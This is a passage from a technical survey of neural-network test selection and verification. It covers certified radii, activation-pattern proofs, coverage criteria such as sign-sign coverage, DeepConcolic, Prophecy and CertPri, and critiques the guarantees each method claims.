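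Pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, so ProbCover measures distance between features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image. The network is trained without labels, and its features for images of the same kind tend to be close together. To choose the radius, ProbCover clusters the images, treats the clusters as classes, and takes the largest δ for which at least 95 per cent of the balls are pure. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, found that ProbCover's results are extremely sensitive to the radius and that this way of setting it often fails.

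A verifier would supply radii without such guesswork. Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, comes closest to this, although the purpose is to classify a pool from a few labels and abstain on uncertain cases, not to test a finished network. The method splits the network into an encoder, which computes the features, and a head, which turns them into class scores. If every labelled input has a margin of at least γ, and L is a Lipschitz constant for the margin in feature space, then ρ = γ / L is a valid certified radius for all of them. A greedy algorithm selects the inputs whose balls contain the most pool members, with the usual 63 per cent guarantee. (Khosravani describes the ball as giving positive evidence for a class without by itself forcing the label. But a positive margin already means that the class has the highest score.)

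The experiments used the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test sets as pools. For each selection, Khosravani trained a head on the labelled inputs and counted the pool inputs whose class was certified. The table gives the highest percentage reached.

| Selection method | CIFAR-10, 50 labels | CIFAR-10, 500 labels | SVHN, 131 labels | SVHN, 1,302 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ball coverage | 80.4 | 85.3 | 77.9 | 60.8 |
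| Random | 51.5 | 85.3 | 68.2 | 84.4 |
| Farthest-first | 13.9 | 42.1 | 33.6 | 58.0 |

With few labels, ball coverage certified much more of the pool than random selection. With ten times as many labels, it did no better than random selection on CIFAR-10 and much worse on SVHN. The greedy guarantee doesn't prevent this because it applies to the number of inputs within a fixed radius, but each new selection leads to a new head with different margins and a different L.

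A certified class is the one that every head consistent with the labels and the limit L would predict. The trained head is one of these, so it would predict the same class, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that this class is correct. The method also requires the head to classify every labelled input correctly, and a failed test, which is what a tester is looking for, violates that requirement.

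Feature space makes the balls useful but weakens label transfer. Two images with nearly equal pixels almost always show the same thing, whereas nearly equal features mean only that the encoder treats the images alike. An encoder that mistakes a certain kind of truck for a car may well place it among the cars, and label transfer then fails at exactly the inputs where the network errs. ProbCover's separate features offer a more independent check, but they give no certified radius for the network under test because it does not compute its scores from them.

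With many labelled inputs, a tester can at least exclude regions where the true label is in doubt. Downing and Bultan (2025), in *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, place balls of one fixed radius around many correctly classified inputs and sample points on their surfaces. If a sample lies in the balls of two inputs with different labels, they do not count it as an error. At the larger radii they tried, this removed 2 to 4 per cent of the apparent errors. The rule can't improve a cover made of certified balls whose tests have all passed, because two such balls with different labels never overlap.

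### Finding faults or certifying regions

A tester looking for errors wants inputs near a class boundary, where certified radii are small. In certification, however, larger radii are better, and *MACER* (2020) trains networks to maximise them.

With two classes, ranking a pool by Gini score can give the exact reverse of ranking it by certified radius. If p is the probability of the predicted class, the Gini score is 2p(1 − p), which falls as the margin grows. A radius computed by dividing the margin by one Lipschitz constant rises with the margin. In the small network, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) have Gini scores of 0.21 and 0.39, and Lipschitz radii of 0.5 and 0.25. With more classes or tighter verifiers, the two orders need not be exact opposites, but small margins still tend to go with small radii.

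In the interval example, the three points with the smallest radii are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.90. Their balls contain half the pool and 18 per cent of the interval, while the cover's balls contain the whole pool and 34 per cent. The cover includes 0.90 only because no other ball contains it, and leaves out 0.60 and 0.20. Leaving them out does no harm if label transfer holds, but if it fails, they are among the most likely places for an error.

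Favouring large certified radii can still find faults. The confident mistakes that uncertainty rankings miss often have large radii, so a selector that favours large balls may pick one. If label transfer holds in that ball, the failed test shows that the network is wrong throughout it.

Selectors that combine several aims already exist, though without certificates. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, search for a subset with both a high average Gini score and high diversity. They describe each image by a vector of features from a separate network and measure diversity as

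GD(S) = det(F × Fᵀ),

where the rows of F are the vectors of the selected images. This is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span. For the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) it is 1, and for the more similar pair (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) it is 0.36. A genetic algorithm starts with random subsets and recombines them to improve both scores. In experiments on four image collections, DeepGD found more distinct faults than the alternatives, by up to 4 percentage points over the second-best method.

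Adding a certified-coverage term to such a search would not affect the individual certificates, since a ball depends on the network and its centre, not on why the tester chose it. But a genetic search has no proved minimum for coverage. If the tester instead greedily maximises the number of covered inputs plus a multiple of the summed Gini scores, the 63 per cent guarantee holds for that total, but coverage alone could be very low. A diversity term can also reduce certification. Farthest-first selection, which spreads the tests as widely as possible, certified the least in Khosravani's experiments.

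The tester can keep a coverage guarantee by using half of the b labels on the greedy cover and half on the most uncertain inputs. By the earlier argument, the b/2 greedy choices cover at least 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39 per cent, of what the best b choices could cover, and the extra tests never shrink the covered region. In image pools where each ball contains no pool member except its centre, the split is unnecessary because every selection of b inputs covers exactly b members of the pool. The tester can then use the whole budget to find faults without losing pool coverage.

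## Activation patterns as units of both coverage and proof

An activation pattern records which ReLU neurons are on and which are off. It groups inputs by how the network processes them, whereas certified balls group inputs by distance and rarely contain more than one image from a pool. Testers can use patterns as coverage targets, and verifiers can prove properties of all the inputs that share a pattern.

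### The four patterns of the small network

The activation pattern determines whether each ReLU passes its input along or returns zero. The inputs that share a pattern make up a linear region, within which every class score is a linear function of the input. The small network has four such regions.

| First neuron | Second neuron | Region | m | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | 2 × x2 | A if x2 > 0, B if x2 < 0 |
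| on | off | x1 + x2 > 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | A |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 > 0 | x2 − x1 | B |
| off | off | x1 + x2 ≤ 0, x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 0 | tie |

Linear programming quickly finds a point that satisfies a list of linear conditions, or shows that none exists. To prove that only class A occurs where the first neuron alone is on, we look for an input in that region with m ≤ 0. Such an input would need x1 + x2 to be both positive and at most zero, so none exists. One proof therefore covers the whole unbounded region.

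Where both neurons are on, the same search finds a counterexample such as (1, −0.5). A test at (1, 0.5) covers this pattern but does not establish the class elsewhere in the region. Adding the condition x2 > 0 leaves a smaller region where the network always predicts A. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (Gopinath, Converse and colleagues, 2019) shows that such a region can be found for any input by adding to its pattern the linear condition that the predicted class has the highest score. For (1, 0.5), the region is every input with 0 < x2 < x1, including (3, 2), which was outside both of the certified balls in the first section.

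The difficulty is the number of regions. With n neurons there can be up to 2ⁿ patterns, although some may be impossible. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng et al.) shows a network with two inputs and four neurons that has 11 linear regions out of 16 conceivable patterns. A network with 1,024 neurons, which is small by current standards, could have far too many to list.

### Safety coverage and sign-sign coverage

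Safety coverage, a criterion that originated with Wicker and colleagues, is the share of linear regions that contain at least one test:

SC(T) = (number of linear regions that contain a test in T) / (number of linear regions).

*Testing Deep Neural Networks* gives this definition but misleadingly calls the regions hyper-rectangles, though the small network's are wedges. Full safety coverage is infeasible for most networks, so the paper proposes weaker criteria based on MC/DC, the rule for testing aviation software.

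Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, the decision "(a > 3 or b = 0) and c ≠ 4" has three conditions, and the tests must show this for each one.

| Test | a > 3 | b = 0 | c ≠ 4 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | true | false | false |
| 2 | true | false | true | true |
| 3 | false | false | true | false |
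| 4 | false | true | true | true |

Tests 2 and 3 differ only in the first condition and have different outcomes, so they show its effect. Tests 3 and 4 do the same for the second condition, and tests 1 and 4 for the third. Tests 1 and 2 alone make every condition and the decision both true and false, but they don't show which condition affects the outcome.

Sign-sign coverage treats a neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. Two tests cover the pair (i, j), with i in one layer and j in the next, if

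- neuron i is on for one test and off for the other,
- neuron j is on for one test and off for the other, and
- every other neuron in i's layer has the same state for both.

A network with four layers of 256 neurons has 196,608 such pairs, a manageable number compared with up to 2^1,024 patterns. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* proves that full safety coverage implies full sign-sign coverage, but this requires every pair to be coverable. If neuron j is on for all inputs, even tests that reach every linear region cannot cover its pairs.

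The third condition is also weaker than it looks, because the other neurons must keep their states but their outputs may change by any amount. In one of the paper's examples, neuron j has the input 2a − 7b + c, where a, b and c are the outputs of the previous layer. Between the two tests, a falls from 0.4 to 0, b rises from 0 to 2, and c stays at 0. The paper counts b as on in both tests, because its input in the first is exactly zero and only a negative input counts as off. The input to j drops from 0.8 to −14, and the criterion attributes j's change of state to a. But the change in b accounts for 14 of the 14.8 units, and if b had stayed at 0, j would not have changed state under the paper's definition.

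On ten small MNIST networks, linear programming produced tests that covered between 86.7 and 100 per cent of the pairs, and each call took less than a second. Between 5.8 and 18.9 per cent of the test pairs were adversarial, meaning that the network assigned different classes to two inputs close enough to count as the same.

### Searching for an input that meets a requirement

Concolic testing, a method from ordinary software testing, combines concrete runs of a program with symbolic analysis by a solver. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted it to neural networks in a tool called DeepConcolic. The tool starts with as little as one input and works as follows:

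1. Run the network on the existing tests, and choose an unmet coverage requirement together with the test that comes closest to meeting it.
2. Use a solver to look for a new input that meets the requirement and is as close as possible to that test.
3. Keep the new input if it is within a set distance of an input with a known label.
4. Otherwise, try again until the allotted effort runs out, then record the requirement as failed.

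At the end, DeepConcolic compares the class of each new test with that of the nearest labelled input. If the classes differ, the test counts as an adversarial example, on the assumption that both inputs have the same true label.

Suppose a tester of the small network starts with the input (0, 1), where only the first neuron is on, and wants to turn on the second. The linear program looks for the closest input with x1 − x2 > 0 and returns a point just beyond (0.5, 0.5).

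For deeper neurons, the linear program has to fix the states of all neurons in the earlier layers. If we add a second layer to the small network with a single neuron, ReLU(B's score − A's score), that neuron is on exactly when the network predicts B. Starting again from (0, 1), the program keeps the first original neuron on and the second off. B's score is then zero, so the new neuron cannot turn on and the program has no solution. The new neuron does turn on at (1, −0.5), but the program excludes that input because both original neurons are on there.

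A linear program without a solution therefore rules out only one pattern of the earlier layers. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* says this method is guaranteed to return a pair of inputs if one exists, but the guarantee covers only inputs that share the fixed states. DeepConcolic's other failures are searches that reached their limit before finding a test. To prove that no input meets a requirement, an exact method must rule out every possible pattern of the earlier layers, as complete verifiers do by branch and bound.

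Sun and colleagues note that one can check quickly whether a given test set meets a requirement, but that deciding whether any test set could do so is NP-complete, so it takes too long in the worst case. If a verifier proves that the added neuron can never turn on within some domain, it also proves that the network never predicts B there, which is a domain guarantee. Exact answers would also make coverage scores more meaningful, because testers could leave out requirements that no input can meet.

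### What DeepConcolic found

Starting from a single image, DeepConcolic reached 97.6 per cent neuron coverage on an MNIST network and 85.0 per cent on a CIFAR-10 network when it measured distance in the maximum norm. DeepXplore, the tool that introduced neuron coverage, reached at most 82.7 and 83.3 per cent, but it finished in seconds, whereas DeepConcolic had a limit of 12 hours.

The table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that DeepConcolic found under each criterion. The distance is either the largest change to any pixel or the number of pixels changed.

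| Criterion | MNIST, largest change | CIFAR-10, largest change | MNIST, pixels changed | CIFAR-10, pixels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 13.93 | 0.79 | 0.53 | 5.59 |
| Sign-sign coverage | 0.02 | 0.36 | not run | not run |
| Boundary coverage | 0.20 | 7.71 | 0.09 | 4.13 |

Sign-sign coverage implies neuron coverage and is therefore stricter, but it produced the lowest error rate in both columns where it appears. Changing only the distance measure cut the rate for neuron coverage on MNIST from 13.93 to 0.53 per cent. These rates seem to depend at least as much on how the solver searches as on what the criterion requires.

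Meeting every requirement does not prove safety. The original small network has three linear regions where x1 is positive, and the inputs (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1) reach all of them. These tests achieve 100 per cent safety coverage, the strictest of these criteria. If the correct answers are A, A and B, the network passes all three tests. But if A is also correct at (1, −0.5), the network is wrong there, even though the first test covered that region. Adding another test in each region would not rule out such errors in general, whereas solving one linear program per region would establish every prediction.

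### A requirement that refutes a Lipschitz constant

Sun and colleagues also define a requirement that testers meet by disproving something. Take a proposed Lipschitz constant c and a small region X around an image. The requirement is to find two inputs x and y in X such that

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ > c × ‖x − y‖,

where F is the network's output. Any such pair proves that c is too small. In the small network, with distances in the maximum norm, moving from (1, 1) to (0.9, 0.9) changes A's score by 0.2. The ratio of output change to input change is 2, which refutes every constant below 2. No pair refutes 2 itself.

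DeepConcolic first searches for the input whose output differs most from that of the central image, then for the input whose output differs most from that of the input it just found, repeating this until it makes no more progress. For one MNIST image, a million random pairs refuted Lipschitz constants only up to 3.23, while this search refuted them up to 10.38. Certified radii based on sampled slopes can therefore be too large. Since the radius is the margin divided by a multiple of the constant, using 3.23 would give a radius more than three times as large as any valid constant allows. However, failing to refute a constant does not prove that it is valid.

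### Properties learned from test data

Fixing every neuron gives regions that are easy to analyse but often tiny. A partial pattern fixes only some neurons and leaves the others free, so it covers many linear regions at once. Gopinath and colleagues propose learning such patterns from data and then proving statements of the form

for every input x, if x follows the pattern, then the output has property P.

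Gopinath and colleagues' tool, later named Prophecy, records the neuron states in one layer for a large set of inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the output from them. Each path through the tree is a candidate pattern. If every recorded input on a path has property P, a verifier checks whether every possible input on that path has it too. They illustrate this with the same two neurons as our small network, though with different layers after them. Two of their five recorded inputs turn both neurons on but give different outcomes, so the tree yields no rule for that pattern.

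They also applied the method to one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, which has six layers of 50 neurons. In the fifth layer they found a pattern for "clear of conflict", the advice that no turn is needed, which 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs followed. The verifier could not prove this pattern at first. It succeeded in five minutes after two refinements, each of which fixed the activation states of more neurons, so the proved version may apply to far fewer inputs.

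Gopinath and colleagues then also fixed the neurons of the earlier layers, which gives convex regions. They proved about 3,600 such properties, taking one minute each on average. Together these covered 5,532 recorded inputs, or about one and a half per proof. Full patterns are therefore little better than certified balls at grouping inputs, even in a network with few input variables.

Learned patterns can also shorten the proof of a domain guarantee. To prove that every input in a domain D gives "clear of conflict", one can prove that every input in D follows a pattern and that the pattern implies "clear of conflict". For one domain, these two proofs together took seven minutes, while a direct proof took 31. The pattern fixed 48 of the 50 neurons in its layer. The intermediate step comes from test data, but the verifier proves it, so the final guarantee does not depend on how representative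 the data were. For a larger domain, however, the best pattern matched only 5,276 of the 7,618 recorded inputs, so it could not support a proof for the whole domain.

### One pattern for a whole class

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per class, across all layers. The pattern includes a neuron if at least a share δ of the class's training inputs put that neuron in the same state. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, so fewer inputs follow it. The table shows the results for the digit 1 in MNIST.

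| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

With δ = 0.99, the verifier Marabou proved that the network assigns class 1 to every input that follows the pattern, anywhere in the input space. The pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 images of the digit 1. This is the source of the claim that such patterns recall 84 per cent of MNIST data, but the published counts for all ten digits give 78 per cent.

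The pattern for δ = 1.00 was too broad to prove. For example, in the small network, the inputs (1, 1) and (1, 0.5) are both in class A, and the only state they share is that the first neuron is on. But (1, −0.5) also has the first neuron on, and the network puts it in class B.

On CIFAR-10, Geng and colleagues combined patterns with balls. They took seven images, each with a known counterexample within a radius of 0.012, and checked whether the network was robust on the part of a larger ball that follows the class's pattern. At a radius of 0.12, Marabou proved robustness for three of the seven images, and only against one particular wrong class for each.

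The original counterexamples still exist, so the network is no more robust than before. The proof applies only to inputs that follow the pattern. Geng and colleagues stress that the larger ball has 10^3,072 times the volume, but the part that follows the pattern could be a tiny fraction of it. These three proofs needed patterns with δ of 0.95 or 0.90. On MNIST, only 8 per cent of test images followed their class's pattern at 0.90.

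### Removing neurons that the proof does not need

A pattern that fixes fewer neurons covers more inputs. In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng and colleagues start with a proved pattern and free one neuron at a time, running the verifier after each change. The neuron stays free if the proof still succeeds, and is fixed again if the proof fails or the verifier runs out of time. If the verifier never times out, the final pattern is minimal, meaning that freeing any other neuron would break the proof.

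They also tried two faster methods. One frees neurons in random groups. The other uses adversarial examples. If the network misclassifies an input, the pattern must exclude that input, so it has to fix at least one neuron whose state is different for that input. In the small network, the pattern "first on, second off" guarantees class A. The input (1, −0.5) is in class B and differs from the pattern only in the second neuron, so that neuron must stay fixed. The table gives the results for the digit 0 on an MNIST network with 1,024 neurons.

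| Method | Neurons fixed | Verifier calls | Test images of a 0 covered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern (δ = 0.99) | 751 | 1 | 71.5 |
| Freeing one neuron at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8 |
| Freeing random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0 |
| Using adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3 |

The gain in coverage is large, and the results for the digits 1 and 4 were similar. On one ACAS Xu region, balls around three reference points had covered 4.23 per cent. A pattern learned from the entire region covered 26.36 per cent, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32.43 per cent. About two-thirds of the region remained unproved, even though the network has only five inputs.

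The method does not yet extend to large image classifiers. For VGG-19, Geng and colleagues estimated patterns over 8,192 neurons but could not verify them. Every adversarial example they generated broke the pattern of the original image's class, which is encouraging but does not verify the patterns.

### What a proved pattern guarantees

Geng and colleagues write that any input covered by a verified pattern "provably belongs to the corresponding class", but the verifier proves only that the network predicts that class. Among the MNIST test images, 24 follow the δ = 0.99 pattern of a digit other than their labelled one. If all ten patterns are proved, the network's predictions for these images must disagree with their labels. Geng and colleagues show several such images and argue that some of the labels are wrong. This is plausible for badly written digits, but a verifier can't check it.

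High coverage is also less informative than it sounds. Checking whether an image follows a pattern requires running the network on it, at least up to the last neuron in the pattern, and running it to the end gives the predicted class directly. The proof therefore adds nothing about the predictions for the 959 test images of a 1. In the extreme case, the "pattern" in which class 1 has the highest score covers every input that the network assigns to class 1, and its proof is trivial. Gopinath and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they warn against choosing a layer too close to the output.

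A proved pattern is more useful when it supports a larger proof, as with ACAS Xu, or when it saves computation. If a pattern in an early layer guarantees the class, the system can return that class without running the remaining layers.

For test selection, patterns group images far better than balls do. The ten δ = 0.99 patterns contain 7,839 of the 10,000 MNIST test images, and Marabou confirmed that no input can follow two of them. A tester could label one image per pattern and assume the label applies to the rest of the group. That assumption would be correct for 7,815 images. But the other 24 are exactly the images in these groups that the network misclassifies, so ten passing tests would reveal none of these errors. The remaining 2,161 images follow none of these patterns and would still need their own tests.

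### Proofs that rely on a monitor

Patterns can use ranges of neuron outputs instead of on and off states. A tester records the lowest and highest output of each neuron on a set of data, and the verifier proves a property for all inputs whose neuron outputs stay within those ranges. When the system is in use, a monitor raises an alarm if an output falls outside its range, and the guarantee applies whenever there is no alarm.

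If we run the small network on (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the first neuron's outputs range from 1.5 to 2 and the second's from 0 to 1. Any input that produces outputs within these ranges has a margin of at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in favour of A, so the proof takes one subtraction. The monitor raises an alarm at (1, −0.5), where the outputs are 0.5 and 1.5. It also raises one at (1, 0.1), although the class there is still A. It accepts (−3, 5), which is far from all three tests but produces the outputs 2 and 0. The proof guarantees that the network predicts A there, but the data give no evidence that A is correct.

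The monitor is not enough without the proof. In the network altered with the tent, all three tests give the same results as before. The input (1, 0.75) keeps all five neurons within their recorded ranges, so the monitor would accept it, yet the network predicts B. An attempted proof would fail and reveal the problem.

To prove a rule, the current version of Prophecy (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) first limits both the inputs and the neuron outputs to the ranges found in the data that follow the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy sets the neuron outputs to those of a single recorded input, and if that fails too, it fixes the input itself. The last attempt always succeeds, because it amounts to one passed test. A successful proof may therefore cover a large region or a single point, depending on which attempt succeeded.

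One rule for the digit 5 covered 4,332 MNIST training images, and Marabou proved it on the first attempt in 15 seconds. But the rule applies to a layer of ten neurons, which are apparently the class scores. It requires the score for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and eight of the other nine scores to be at most 1,778.3, so only the comparison with the digit 9 needed a proof. A rule for the digit 2 in the preceding layer was harder to prove. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved it against six of the nine other digits and run out of time on the other three.

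Prophecy learned both rules from images that the network classified correctly, but Marabou checked only that the predicted class was 5 or 2. The evidence that these predictions are correct still comes only from the data. Of the new images that followed the rule for 2, 94.7 per cent were correctly classified as 2, compared with 100 per cent in training. For CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, a rule for correct classification held on all the training images that followed it, but on only 67 per cent of such test images.

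Prophecy can also run as a monitor that labels new predictions "correct", "incorrect" or "uncertain". As Gopinath and colleagues describe it, this monitor checks the learned rules but not the recorded ranges assumed in the proof. An input can follow a proved rule but lie outside those ranges, where the proof doesn't apply. A monitor can extend the guarantee to the running system only if it checks every condition used in the proof, including the limits on the input.

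## Test rankings described as certifiable

Proofs about patterns and balls apply to regions of inputs, but a tester who can label only a few inputs often needs a ranking of the pool. Zheng and colleagues describe CertPri as the first ranking method with a formal guarantee.

### The quantity that CertPri bounds

For each input, CertPri sets a target slightly above the network's present confidence. If p is the probability that the network gives to its predicted class, the target is

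t = min{p × [1 + ln(1 + p)], 1}.

At p = 0.5, for example, the target t is 0.70. The movement cost is the size of the smallest change to the input that raises the probability to t. Zheng and colleagues expect misclassified inputs to have low movement costs, because they contain features of several classes and a small change makes one class dominate. CertPri therefore puts the inputs with the lowest movement costs first.

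The theorem gives a lower limit on the cost. If L is a Lipschitz constant for the probability, a change of size r can raise it by at most L × r. No change smaller than

γ = (t − p) / L

can therefore reach the target. (The printed theorem has this backwards, with every change up to γ reaching the target. A change of zero refutes that, and the proof below it derives the correct version.)

In the small network, the input (1, 0.1) has a margin of 0.2, so p is 0.55 and the target t is 0.79. Reaching t requires raising x2 to about 0.66, a movement cost of 0.56 in straight-line distance. The probability changes by at most 0.5 per unit of distance, so γ = 0.24/0.5 = 0.48 is a valid lower limit on the movement cost. But the class changes at x2 = 0, only 0.1 away. CertPri measures the distance to greater confidence in the same class, while a certified radius bounds the distance to a change of class.

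A low cost is also only a statistical sign of an error. On 5,000 ImageNet images, the costs of correct and incorrect predictions differed significantly.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing for confident predictions. Once p exceeds about 0.66, the target is 1, which softmax probabilities approach but never reach, so the true cost is infinite and any number is a valid lower limit. In the version for regression networks, the target for an output y is y + |y| × ln(1 + tanh y), clipped to the valid range, so an output of exactly zero is its own target. An input for which a steering network predicts "straight ahead" would therefore have a cost of zero and go to the top of the list, whether or not the road bends.

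### From the theorem to the program

The theorem needs a true upper limit on how fast the probability changes. CertPri estimates one as follows:

1. Pick 60 random points near the input, in six batches of ten. The sampling radius is 4 per cent of the largest input value.
2. Compute the length of the gradient at each point, which is the steepest slope there, and keep the largest value in each batch.
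3. Fit a Weibull distribution to the six maxima and use its upper end point as L.
4. Divide the gap t − p by L, and sort the pool by the result.

The third step relies on extreme value theory, according to which the maxima of large batches tend to follow one of three families of distributions. The Weibull family used here has a finite upper limit, which is taken as the steepest slope that sampling might have missed, but this limit is estimated from only six numbers. If the true slope is steeper than the estimate anywhere relevant to the guarantee, γ is too large and the guarantee is false.

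The printed algorithm also leaves the location and scale out of its end-point formula. A fitted distribution with location u, scale σ and shape ξ has its end point at u − σ/ξ, but CertPri uses −1/ξ, which assumes that u is 0 and σ is 1. With u = 4, σ = 1 and ξ = −0.5, the end point is 6, but the formula gives 2, so γ comes out three times too large. Doubling every gradient would not change the formula's result, even though the correct end point would double.

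The other problem is that slopes sampled inside a small ball don't show how steep the network is outside it. In the network with the tent, every gradient within 0.04 of the input (1, 0.5) has length 2. Dividing the margin, 1, by this length gives an estimated distance of 0.5 to a change of class, but the tent changes the class only 0.17 away. CertPri doesn't cap its estimate at the sampling radius, 0.04, as a sound method would.

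The theorem also assumes that the network is differentiable, but a ReLU has a kink at zero. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) gives an example in which the software package PyTorch computes the wrong slope at zero. The function 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. This gap is the easiest to close, because random points almost never land on a kink and Zheng and colleagues give an extension to ReLU networks in a supplement. Even if the network were differentiable, though, the estimate of L would not be a limit.

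### The dispute over CLEVER

CertPri takes its estimation technique from CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. CLEVER divides the margin by an estimate of the margin's Lipschitz constant, so it does estimate the distance to a change of class. It caps the result at the sampling radius and uses 500 batches of 1,024 gradients, while CertPri uses six batches of ten.

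The estimate can fail even with 512,000 gradients. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER scores with the sizes of successful attacks on three ImageNet networks. For 15 to 25 per cent of images on Inception-v3, depending on the attack's target class, the score exceeded the straight-line size of a change that fooled the network, so it was not a valid lower bound. On the other two networks, this happened for at most 4 per cent of images. Weng and colleagues describe the excess as fairly small and consistently call CLEVER an estimate of a lower bound.

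Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network, rounding each input value to one of 255 levels. The network is as easy to fool as before, but its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would treat its output as constant. CLEVER assumes a Lipschitz constant, which a true staircase lacks, so Goodfellow replaces the jumps with very steep ramps that satisfy the assumption and are almost as hard to hit by sampling. For a network with one input, if the ramps take up a thousandth of the range, 60 randomly sampled points miss all of them 94 per cent of the time.

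Goodfellow's practical worry was that users wouldn't notice such failures. Numerical rounding can also reduce gradients to zero, for instance when a sigmoid unit saturates. A user who gets a good score can't tell whether the network is robust or its gradients have vanished.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that CLEVER is a tool for designers who know how their network processes its input. Such designers can ignore input rounding when computing gradients and use the slope of the network behind it. They tested this on a 121-layer ImageNet network with two kinds of input rounding. The average score against the runner-up class was 0.142 without rounding, and 0.102 and 0.115 with the two kinds of rounding, so rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They also noted that CLEVER uses the raw class scores, which avoids saturation in the final layer.

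The reply deals with staircases that the designer knows about, and Goodfellow had already allowed that an informed user might get reasonable estimates. Such an estimate is still not a proof. The point about raw scores doesn't help CertPri either, because it uses softmax probabilities, which do saturate. Zheng and colleagues report vanishing gradients on speech and graph data, and their results improved when they enlarged the sampling radius to 5 per cent.

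*A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (2022) later measured the error by computing exact constants for very small networks. On one network chosen to be difficult, CLEVER's estimate was 12.74 per cent too low, which would make a bound about 15 per cent too large. In a series of networks with one input, the estimates were about 1 per cent too low on average. One estimate was 127 when the true constant was 2.45. An overestimate like this would keep the bound valid, but it would make the value used for ranking 52 times too small.

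A typical error of 1 per cent hardly matters for ranking, but it does matter for a guarantee, and sound alternatives exist. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) derives proved upper limits for networks as large as VGG-16. Using such a limit for L would make γ a lower bound on the movement cost wherever the target is below 1, provided the limit covers the whole region. The bounds would probably be much looser, and nobody seems to have tested whether the resulting order still finds errors.

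### What the experiments measured

Zheng and colleagues tested CertPri on 50 combinations of a network and a pool, covering images, text, speech, radio signals, graphs and tables. Four image classifiers, each under eight conditions, account for 32 of the 50, so the combinations are less varied than that list suggests. They compared CertPri with two methods based on surprise, two based on confidence (one of them DeepGini), and PRIMA, which alters the inputs and the network and checks which predictions change.

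For classifiers, the score is the area under the curve of errors found against inputs checked, divided by the area for a perfect ranking. A random order scores about 1/(2 − q), where q is the share of the pool that is misclassified. This gives 0.53 when q is 0.1 and 0.67 when q is 0.5. The table gives average scores over whole pools. The last two columns cover image pools in which half the inputs had been attacked.

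| Method | All classification pools | Ordinary attacks | Attacks on the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.729 | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| PRIMA | 0.767 | 0.851 | 0.567 |
| CertPri | 0.904 | 0.944 | 0.883 |

CertPri's headline gain of 53.97 per cent is the mean of 35 percentages, one for each rival method at each of five cut-offs, with classification and regression counted separately. Comparisons with weak methods raise this mean a great deal. Against PRIMA, the strongest rival, the average gain was 18.65 per cent, which is still a clear improvement. CertPri was also far faster than PRIMA. On one network, it took 29 seconds per 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, while PRIMA took 1,650 and DeepGini took 7.

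Twelve of the 44 classification pools also contained attacks designed to defeat CertPri's rivals. One attack made misclassified images look unsurprising, another raised the network's confidence in its wrong answer to as much as 0.99, and a third disrupted the features that PRIMA relies on. None targeted the movement cost. The theorem does not support Zheng and colleagues' claim that an attacker cannot target this cost because it has a formal guarantee. The theorem limits how quickly one input can reach its own target, and an attacker who alters the input also alters p, t and the sampled gradients. CertPri kept between 99.9 and 103.6 per cent of its original score under these attacks, while its rivals kept 50 to 71 per cent, which shows that attacks on other methods transfer poorly to CertPri. An attack that searched for misclassified inputs with high estimated movement costs would be a fairer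 test.

Part of this resistance has a more ordinary explanation. In a two-class network with confidence p, margin slope s and a small sampling ball, a correctly computed γ is about ln(1 + p)/((1 − p) × s) for p below 0.66 and 1/(p × s) above it. At equal slope, γ rises from 0.81/s at p = 0.5 to 1.5/s at 0.66, then falls to 1.0/s at 0.99. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer to 0.99 therefore doesn't move it to the bottom of the list, whereas it does with DeepGini.

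Zheng and colleagues left out coverage-based rankings because earlier work had found them much less effective. That choice is reasonable for most classifiers, but less so for regression, where only one surprise-based method and PRIMA were left for comparison. Four of the six regression pools came from a steering network, and steering was the task on which neuron coverage found the most errors in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues.

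*When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) compares a new ranking method, DuFP, with 22 others, including CertPri. DuFP came first in 14 of 18 settings and second in the other four. Although CertPri is presented as generic, its official code did not work with BERT, a widely used language model.

### Ranking with monitors

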